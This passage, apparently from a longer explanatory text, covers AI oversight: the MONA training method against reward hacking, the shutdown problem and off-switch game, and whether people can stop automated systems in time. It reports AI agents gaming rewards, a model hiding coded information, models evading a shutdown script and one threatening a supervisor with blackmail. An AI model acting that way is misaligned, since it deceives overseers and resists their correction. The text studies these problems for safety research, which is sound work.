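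Farquhar and colleagues set the approval for each move by calculating how good it would be for an agent that behaved as intended. With this perfect approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box. The further ahead the agent optimised, the more often it blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to optimise further ahead to manage the task. But even with large errors, there was a planning distance at which it did well without blocking the camera. MONA also retrained an agent that had started out always blocking the camera, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the exploit.

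A fourth environment gave no useful comparison because ordinary training produced no stable exploit for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other but settled into bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

The three successful experiments show that the mechanism works when an exploit needs several steps. But the researchers designed each environment around an exploit they already knew about, and the two environments with language models had only two steps, so we can't tell from the results how much MONA would help in realistic training.

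### When approval depends on results

MONA works only if the overseer bases approval on what they expect to happen, not on what did happen. Suppose the overseer lets the agent finish, adds up the later rewards and uses the total as the approval for the first step. Then A equals the terms that MONA removed, so the formula is again the one for ordinary reinforcement learning, and the agent can learn the same exploits.

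Approval that uses results less directly can also cause problems. In a variant of the loan experiment, a separate copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as approval. This copy was no longer being trained, so the agent couldn't develop a shared code with it. But the agent could still learn which tone made the copy accept or reject a loan, and nationality again affected the decisions.

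Farquhar and colleagues think the safest approval comes from overseers who ask whether a step would help if they had to finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, because judging a plan is easier than carrying it out. They therefore expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful the step would be if the agent carried on. Getting that prediction from someone better informed can bring back the original problem. If the overseer used a prediction market to forecast the loan agent's reward, traders might notice the coded nationality and forecast a high reward without mentioning the code.

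*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies the effect of using a trained model to give approval instead of a perfect calculation. The table compares Heath's best result with the original ones.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

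Heath reproduced the first two rows only in part. He confirmed them from the original researchers' released data and reran a simpler version that calculates the agent's policy without a neural network, but he did not repeat the full neural-network training.

For the third row, Heath trained one model to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the exploit. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The agent avoided the exploit, but in about 88 per cent of cases it didn't do the task properly either, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings once.

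Heath also trained his approval model on examples of the exploit, which an overseer who couldn't recognise the exploit couldn't provide. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether MONA works when nobody can detect the scheme, which is its main promise. Heath also didn't test approval based on achieved outcomes, so the evidence that such approval brings exploits back still comes from the loan experiment and the formula itself.

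### Steps that only look good

MONA trains the agent to raise approval, which is a proxy. If the agent can game the approval in one step, MONA offers no protection. In the programming experiment, the agent could have used the second step alone to write a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. MONA would prevent very little if a whole research project counted as one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

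Even a small step can mislead an overseer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that use a search tool as required and then guess the answer without using what they found. An overseer judging the search step would have no reason to reject it. Accurate step rewards also require expertise and careful labelling, as another survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), notes.

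An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) suggested that training a language model on human approval could make people worse at judging its work. People judged the language model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means training a language model against a reward model. Thirty-five people had three minutes each to check an answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to check a program.

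| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct work barely changed. The trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. For programs, the training reward was based on passing the two simplest tests for each problem rather than on a learned model, because judges tended to write a few simple tests. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

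These figures now look doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. It would be wrong to cite the table as a measure of how much normal training leads models to mislead people. But they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say models have also misled people in practice.

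Wen's judges also differed from MONA's overseers in that they looked at finished work and could check it against a passage or run the program. An overseer approving a step in advance may have only the agent's argument for it. But a single step is usually shorter and simpler than a finished piece of work, so it should be easier to judge.

Wen and colleagues list four ways AI systems could help the judges: breaking a task into parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer, and debating it with other models. As of 2024, researchers had not tested most of this work on subtle, misleading errors, where judges need the most help. Farquhar and colleagues add that judges can take their time, because developers can collect approval before training, so an overseer could commission a whole research project to judge one kind of step. They also suggest letting the agent explain why its action is a good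 idea, but warn that this can make a single step easier to game.

Christiano's answer was to make the overseer and the agent more capable together, with existing agents helping each new overseer. An overseer would then need to be only slightly more capable than the agent. This seems plausible as long as the helpers are reliable, but a helper that had learned to look convincing could pass its faults on to the next overseer.

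### What MONA gives up

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, but they recognised it as brilliant after the game. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have had great difficulty learning it because people could not foresee its value. Ordinary reinforcement learning could find it because winning at Go is perfectly defined, so a plan that wins is good even if it looks strange.

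An agent trained with MONA can perform better than its overseer. Suppose a chess player can judge accurately how well she would do from any position. An agent that uses her judgement to compare every legal move and always picks the best one will play at least as well as she does, and often better, because it never overlooks a move. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this and show that MONA would find the best possible policy if the approval were perfect, though nobody can give perfect approval on a difficult task.

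Training on human approval of each step gives up the most performance when a final check is reliable and people can't foresee the best plans, as in Go. It gives up the least when plans take a very long time to produce results, because ordinary training would have few results to learn from. In between, developers have to weigh the good plans they would miss against the harmful ones they would avoid. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is most valuable when final checks are imperfect and developers don't trust themselves to judge every step the agent takes on its own initiative.

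In January 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They advised trying better monitoring first, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for developers who can't accept even a few disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. As in METR's warning about monitors, ordinary training against a scanner for malicious code may teach an agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compression earns no extra reward unless the overseer considers it useful.

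The case for waiting has weakened since then. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, people found out only after the damage had begun, though this doesn't show that training with MONA would have prevented the attack.

Human foresight can also be badly wrong. Before the heart drug trial, many doctors would have approved of using drugs to suppress premature beats, and a system trained on their approval would have learned to prescribe them. Overseers can learn from such a trial and change what they approve, as long as they understand why the old advice was wrong. If they instead raised their approval of whatever had scored well when the agent tried it, the method would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

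## Whether a machine has reason to let itself be stopped

Wiener wanted a handle in the self-steering car so that he could take over if it headed for a tree. The handle would work because the car couldn't disconnect it. A more capable system might be able to disable its off switch, copy itself to another server or talk people out of pressing the switch. Its goal would then partly determine whether people could stop it. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley contrasts such systems with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that people could shut it down, and it couldn't prevent them.

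### Why an off switch gets in the way of a goal

The usual argument is that a machine has reason to avoid being switched off because it can't achieve its goal once it is off, even if it has no survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot gets 1 point for delivering coffee, loses 0.02 points if it disables its off switch, and otherwise has a 10 per cent chance of being switched off on the way. It gets 0.9 points on average if it leaves the switch alone and 0.98 if it disables it, so it disables the switch.

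The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time, if the agent knows about the switch, can tamper with it, plans ahead, and has no other goal that outweighs the benefit of tampering. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that people who worry about shutdown have not justified assuming the last condition. If the coffee robot also lost 0.2 points for disobeying its owner, tampering would earn it only 0.78 points, and it would leave the switch alone.

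Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, agents that prefer their shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running but also prefer to stop when asked. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering. Thorstad answers that this training would be needed only if the agent didn't already care about what people want.

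Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argue that if training leaves an agent's goals completely open in situations it never met, shutdown will rarely be its best option there, because there are so many others. With nine comparable alternatives, shutdown would be best at most about one time in ten. Thorstad objects that what agents learn in training does carry over to new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one. This is a good objection to treating all goals as equally likely, but it applies to shutdown only if training has included something similar to a shutdown request.

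An agent's reward also affects how much it stands to lose. Suppose someone may stop an agent after nine of a task's ten steps. If it earns 1 point per step, it has only 1 point left to lose. If it earns 10 points for the finished result and nothing before that, it could lose all 10. Rewarding only the result can therefore give an agent its strongest reason to avoid interruption just before the end. Thornley also proves that more patient agents will pay more now to control the button later, and an agent needs patience to be useful on long tasks. (MONA removes this incentive by giving actions no credit for later rewards.)

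### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that has a reason to leave its off switch alone. It aims to give a person what she wants but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to her. If it defers, it proposes the action and waits for her to allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and she knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore gains 4 by deferring instead of acting.

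This gain comes from the information in her decision. If lightning switched the machine off at random, the machine would have no reason to wait for it, because lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one.

People make mistakes, however. If the person misjudges the action with probability ε, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε.

With ε = 0.1, that is 5. With ε = 0.4, it is 2, the same as acting at once, so the machine no longer has a reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

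The reason to defer also disappears as the machine becomes certain. If the action is good with probability p and the person errs with probability ε, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10ε, so deferring is better by 10(1 − p − ε). A machine that would otherwise act therefore gains by deferring only if ε is less than 1 − p, the probability that the action is bad.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Gain from deferring | Error rate that removes the gain |
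|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the person is perfectly rational, and that a machine certain of her preferences has no reason to defer if she is not. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the person communicates her preferences to the machine. It likewise finds that if she is not fully rational, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

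Developers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because that would make it much less useful. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine served people best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives an example in which a confident machine gains very little by asking. An assistant called Rob is considering whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might mishear her answer. If he confuses yes and no with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so booking at once is better if the error rate is above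 about 1.2 per cent.

Neth also questions whether a machine would always value information. The proof that free information can't be expected to hurt assumes an agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is often too hard to compute, and an agent that allows for its own mistakes may have reason to turn down free information. These problems matter little when deferring gains a lot, but they could change the decision when deferring gains half a point in 40.

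### When the machine is wrong about what people want

In the worked example, the machine had the right probabilities. But people need an off switch most when a machine is mistaken, and Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen then. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach behind the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences that it has to learn.)

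In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is also a 10 per cent chance that programmers have made a sign error that makes the machine count the −50 as +54. Because 2 and 54 are both more than 1, the faulty machine will take the risky route whatever she tells it. The fault and the bad outcome occur together 5 per cent of the time, which loses her 2.5 on average, more than the machine's best possible result of 2.

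Adding an off switch to the risky route doesn't help. The faulty machine is still uncertain about what the person wants, but every possibility it considers gives it a reason to continue.

Programmers could instead force the machine to shut down whenever she orders it to. She could then tell it to take the safe route and shut it down if it disobeyed, which would be worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty version finds a way around the part of the route where the switch works, it will go that way.

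Carey concludes that the mathematical results about uncertain machines are no substitute for a working shutdown button. The criticism is serious because the results assume that programmers have correctly described what the machine should be uncertain about, and people want the button partly in case they haven't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effect of such mistakes for future work.

Another objection, which AI safety researchers call the problem of fully updated deference, applies even if the programmers made no mistakes. A machine that defers in order to learn has no reason to keep deferring once it has learned all it can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information. If there were another source, a machine might disable its off switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

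Suppose the person in the worked example is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so deferring to her is worth 5.5. If the machine could judge the action from her old emails and be wrong only 2 per cent of the time, relying on the emails would be worth 5.8. Bypassing her would then be better for her too. But if the machine were wrong about how reliable the emails were, she would have lost her chance to stop it.

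Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is itself new evidence. Suppose a machine is 99 per cent sure that an action is good, and the person, who is wrong 5 per cent of the time, asks it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the machine should now be about 84 per cent sure. If a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, it will still go ahead. If a bad action would lose 500 instead, the action was worth 4.9 on average before the request, so the machine would have acted. After the request, the average falls to about −72, so the machine should stop.

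Thorstad's point is therefore strongest where a mistake would be catastrophic, which is also where an off switch matters most. But it doesn't help with Carey's faulty machine. If the person's request led that machine to conclude that the true value was −50, it would treat this as +54 and have even more reason to go on.

### When the machine knows something people do not

A machine that shares a person's goals may do better to bypass her when each knows something the other doesn't, even if neither makes mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that helps a user delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant receives code that works only on the older version ("legacy" code) or only on the newer one ("modern" code), and only the assistant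 knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case. Not running it is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code but can't tell the user which kind it is. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. Over all four cases, always asking is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

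The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This arrangement is worth (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75 on average. Garber and colleagues show that it is the best arrangement if the two can't communicate further.

This example shows how opacity can weaken the reason to defer. The user reasons perfectly, but she can't tell from the request which kind of code she is approving. Her decision is always right for modern code and always wrong for legacy code. The assistant can see which kind it has, so it has a reason to bypass her when the code is legacy.

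If the assistant could tell her which kind it was, she would allow only the two good combinations. The average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and she would keep the final decision. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can tell a rational person everything it has observed can always defer without loss. With less than full communication, though, giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, or letting them exchange a limited message can make the assistant defer less often.

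The arrangement worth 1.75 is better only if the assistant shares the user's goals. A user who isn't sure that it does might give up 0.75 on average to have an assistant that always asks.

### Paying a machine to accept shutdown

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues proposed a broader standard. As quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they called a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite its default incentives to resist. *Human Control* (2023) lists their four conditions:

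- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, people's attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It repairs safety measures such as the off switch if they break, or at least reports the problem.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it changes itself or builds new systems.

Rewarding a machine for shutting down could make shutdown acceptable to it, but the size of the reward is a problem. Suppose a machine, like Carey's faulty one, expects 54 points from carrying on. A reward of 50 for shutting down gives it a reason to resist, while a reward of 60 gives it a reason to get itself shut down. With the higher reward, a properly working machine might also stop instead of doing its job.

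Stuart Armstrong's 2010 proposal, utility indifference, gives the machine, if it is shut down, exactly the score it would otherwise expect, in this case 54 points. The machine then has no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. But it will take its off switch apart if it can use the parts for something worth even 0.01 points. It also has no reason to repair a broken switch or to include one in a machine it builds, so it fails the last two conditions of corrigibility.

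Carey considers requiring the machine to defer to people whenever its options are tied. But utility indifference creates a tie wherever shutdown is possible, so the machine would have to defer to people all the time and would lose the autonomy that made it useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report a similar limit in work by Soares and colleagues, who could at best make a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

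### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

A system can also learn by trial and error to avoid interruptions. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for a delivery by a short route and 7 by a long one. On half of its trips by the short route, an operator makes it stand still until the delivery earns no points. The short route now averages 5 points, so the robot may learn to take the long route and avoid the operator.

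Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learning algorithms that interruptions do not affect in this way. They proved that one common algorithm, Q-learning, already has this property, and that another, Sarsa, needs only a simple change. Both estimate an action's value by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of what comes next. Q-learning bases this future value on the best action available, even if the operator forced the robot to do something else, so it can still learn that the short route is worth 10. Sarsa bases it on the action that actually followed, including a forced stop, so its estimate falls towards 5. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, roughly describes the remedy as updating after an interruption as if the agent had received the reward it expected.

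In the off-switch game, the machine treats an interruption as evidence that its action was bad, whereas a safely interruptible agent learns nothing from it. Learning nothing is sensible if the operator stopped the robot to let a forklift pass, but it wastes information if the robot was about to damage something. Safe interruptibility also doesn't solve the coffee robot's problem, because an agent that understands what its switch does can plan to disable it without ever having been interrupted. Yudkowsky accordingly describes interruptibility as only one part of corrigibility.

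### Agents with no preference for a longer run

Utility indifference fails because a tiny bonus can break a tie. Thornley's solution relies on what he calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference that a small bonus does not change. For example, someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none if the law job pays £100 a year more.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good hour's work to a bad hour's work, and a good day's work to a bad day's work, but has no preference between an hour's work and a day's work. If it can choose how long to run, it picks a length at random and then does the best it can in that time. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent will never give anything up just to change when shutdown is likely.

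Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* with questions like the following. An AI system summarising a legal case can write a script that makes an early shutdown less likely, but writing it leaves less time for the summary.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
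| No script | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its average score will write the script, but an agent of the kind Thornley wants will not, because writing it lowers its score by 2 points whether shutdown comes early or late.

To train such agents, the researchers reduce the reward for a run length each time the agent chooses it again, so the agent does best by varying its choice. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, an earlier paper by Thornley et al., tested simple agents in small grid worlds. Cullen and colleagues trained more complex agents on grids and fine-tuned four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They measured how evenly each system chose between two run lengths, on a scale from 0 (always the same one) to 1 (an even split).

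With an ordinary reward, the language models scored at most 0.06. With the new reward, they scored between 0.65 and 0.88 and still almost always chose the best work available for that length. On questions like the legal one, they paid to influence shutdown less often than with the ordinary reward, by 5 to 20 percentage points overall and by 17 to 27 points when paying brought only a small benefit. These figures come from an October 2026 update, made after the researchers found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier language-model results.

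The results are encouraging, but the language models were small and answered written questions about an imagined shutdown. A capable agent might treat a real shutdown differently.

Thorstad's main objection is that these agents perform worse. In one training question, a model can produce an analysis that scores 5 if it shuts down early, or 9 if it shuts down late. An agent that chooses each length half the time scores 7 on average, two points less than one that always runs longer. If the longer run scored 900, the agent would still stop early half the time. The researchers' measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss because it compares each result only with the best possible result for the same length.

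Cullen and colleagues accept that the average score would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But an agent that maximised it would prefer longer runs, and so might resist shutdown. The loss is largest when agents choose their own running time, so developers could avoid much of it by setting the running time themselves.

### Language models and shutdown instructions

Researchers have also tested whether existing language models accept shutdown. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, models worked through maths problems and then learned that requesting the next one would run a script to shut them down. Some of the most capable models usually found a way to keep working. Telling the models to allow the shutdown nearly eliminated this behaviour in some but not all of them. In another test, a model read fictional emails about a supervisor who planned to shut it down. The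 model then threatened to reveal the supervisor's affair unless he cancelled the plan.

Some researchers see these results as early evidence that models resist shutdown. Others think the models in the maths experiment were confused by conflicting instructions, since they were told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in the models they tested when the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad adds that a single experiment, in which carrying on did no serious harm, is weak evidence about what models would do in a catastrophe.

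A model that carries on to finish its task would still fit the original argument, since the coffee robot had no drive to survive either. The DeepMind result is still reassuring, because developers can correct an unclear instruction much more easily than a goal that training has produced. It is less reassuring if they discover the problem only in an emergency, because, like Wiener's apprentice, they would have to find the right words while the harm continued.

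## Whether people can stop it in time

A machine that never resists shutdown is still dangerous if people press the switch too late. In Wiener's self-steering car, the passenger needs more than a handle. In general, people have a usable means of intervention only if five conditions hold:

1. Someone sees the relevant information.
2. They understand what it means.
3. They have time to act.
4. They have a control that works.
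5. They can still undo or contain the harm.

Each condition can fail while the other four hold.

| Condition that fails | What happens in the car |
|---|---|
| Seeing | Fog hides the tree |
| Understanding | The passenger sees the car leave the road but thinks it is taking a short cut |
| Time | The tree comes into view half a second before the crash |
| Control | The handle has come loose |
| Undoing or containing | The passenger stops the car at once, but it has already hit a cyclist |

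Safeguards that look good individually can therefore be weak together. If each of the five conditions holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). The figure is higher if failures tend to coincide, but then people who lose one safeguard are likely to lose others too.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated order router, SMARS, malfunctioned and lost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and described what happened in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

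The router split customers' orders into smaller ones, which it sent to the market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the count to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a count to stop it. It made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes for 212 customer orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. The loss averaged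 about $10 million for every minute the router ran.

This was a software fault rather than a proxy failure, but it shows how hard it can be to stop a fast process even when everyone agrees that it should stop.

From 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the mistake. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

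When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits that staff were supposed to enforce. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made it less accurate.

Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those servers too. Stopping the router did not undo the harm, because Knight still held the unwanted positions and took its loss on them.

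Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Stopping before anyone understands

Knight's staff tried to understand the fault before stopping the router. An automatic limit stops the orders first, and people can look for the fault afterwards. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, a working limit would have stopped the router in less than a second. Knight already had such automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

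Stock exchanges use the same principle for whole markets. US exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, they stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, except in the last 35 minutes of the day. If the fall reaches 20 per cent, they close for the day. The 7 per cent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. The exchanges didn't have to know why prices were falling before they stopped trading, and traders could use the 15 minutes to find out.

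A circuit breaker responds only to the quantity it measures. The market-wide breaker would not have stopped Knight, because the index hardly moved that day. Knight needed a breaker on the router itself, such as one that compared the orders entering it with the orders leaving it, as the SEC suggested.

People also react to the threshold. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before the rule could prevent them from selling.

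Accepting some false alarms is often worthwhile. Suppose stopping the router for five minutes would cost Knight $100,000 of business, while leaving a real fault running for those five minutes would cost it $50 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 0.2 per cent, so someone who waits until they are fairly sure will act far too late.

This reasoning assumes that stopping is safe. Shutting down an aircraft's engines in flight is not safe, so an aircraft needs an automatic response that keeps it stable or a pilot who can take over.

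### People who watch machines

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why a person who only watches an automatic system is poorly prepared to take over from it. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Studies of vigilance have found that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. If an operator watched for only the first half hour of an eight-hour shift, she would have about a 6 per cent chance of being attentive when a fault appeared at a random moment. Making her write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.

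Skills also fade without use. An operator who is out of practice may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, where an experienced one would make a few smooth adjustments. Operators will probably have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time.

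Automation can also hide a fault. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings steady until it no longer can, so people may see the first sign only when the leak is already beyond control. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

Designers often automate a decision because a computer can make it faster and take more into account than a person can. The person then can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, a problem close to Wiener's point about time scales. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If she has to check the details, the computer must work at a speed and by methods she can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient.

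Bainbridge says the right response to a failure depends on how quickly it develops. If people can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. If the process fails within a few seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. Where no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process.

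Operators benefit from practice, either on a simulator or by running the process by hand for a short time each shift. The systems that fail least often may need the most training, because normal work gives their operators so little practice.

### Approving and interrupting AI agents

People who use AI coding agents are often in the position of Bainbridge's operator. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and over time they stop looking closely at what they approve.

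The 93 per cent figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 93 per cent of the requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would accept 93 per cent too. To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests people should have refused.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that meets this requirement. Participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the agent had to do. For example, it called the airport unasked and read bank records to help plan a travel budget. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that a person explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that took place. The experiment had 113 participants and also tested rules that people wrote in advance. These rules blocked less overreach than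 asking the person about each action or having an AI model review each one. The day was simulated, though, and people may be more careful with their own bank records.

Records of real use show that people supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic thinks users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

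This is plausible, but the records can't show whether the new method is safer. Users made 17 per cent of interruptions because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because they already had enough help. The records also leave out interruptions that should have happened. If an agent deletes the wrong file and nobody notices, the session looks the same as a successful one. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent before their 750th session, so those who remained may always have been more trusting.

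Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73 per cent seemed to have some human involvement, and only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. Claude made these estimates from each action alone, without seeing the rest of the task. Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a person reviewed it later. Human involvement was less common for the most complex tasks (67 per cent) than for the simplest (87 per cent), perhaps because approving every step is impractical in a long task.

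Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about approving seven kinds of action by coding agents, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. They found that 64 per cent often approved at least one kind without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 per cent. A careful reader of the finished code can miss a harmful action, because a command that exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

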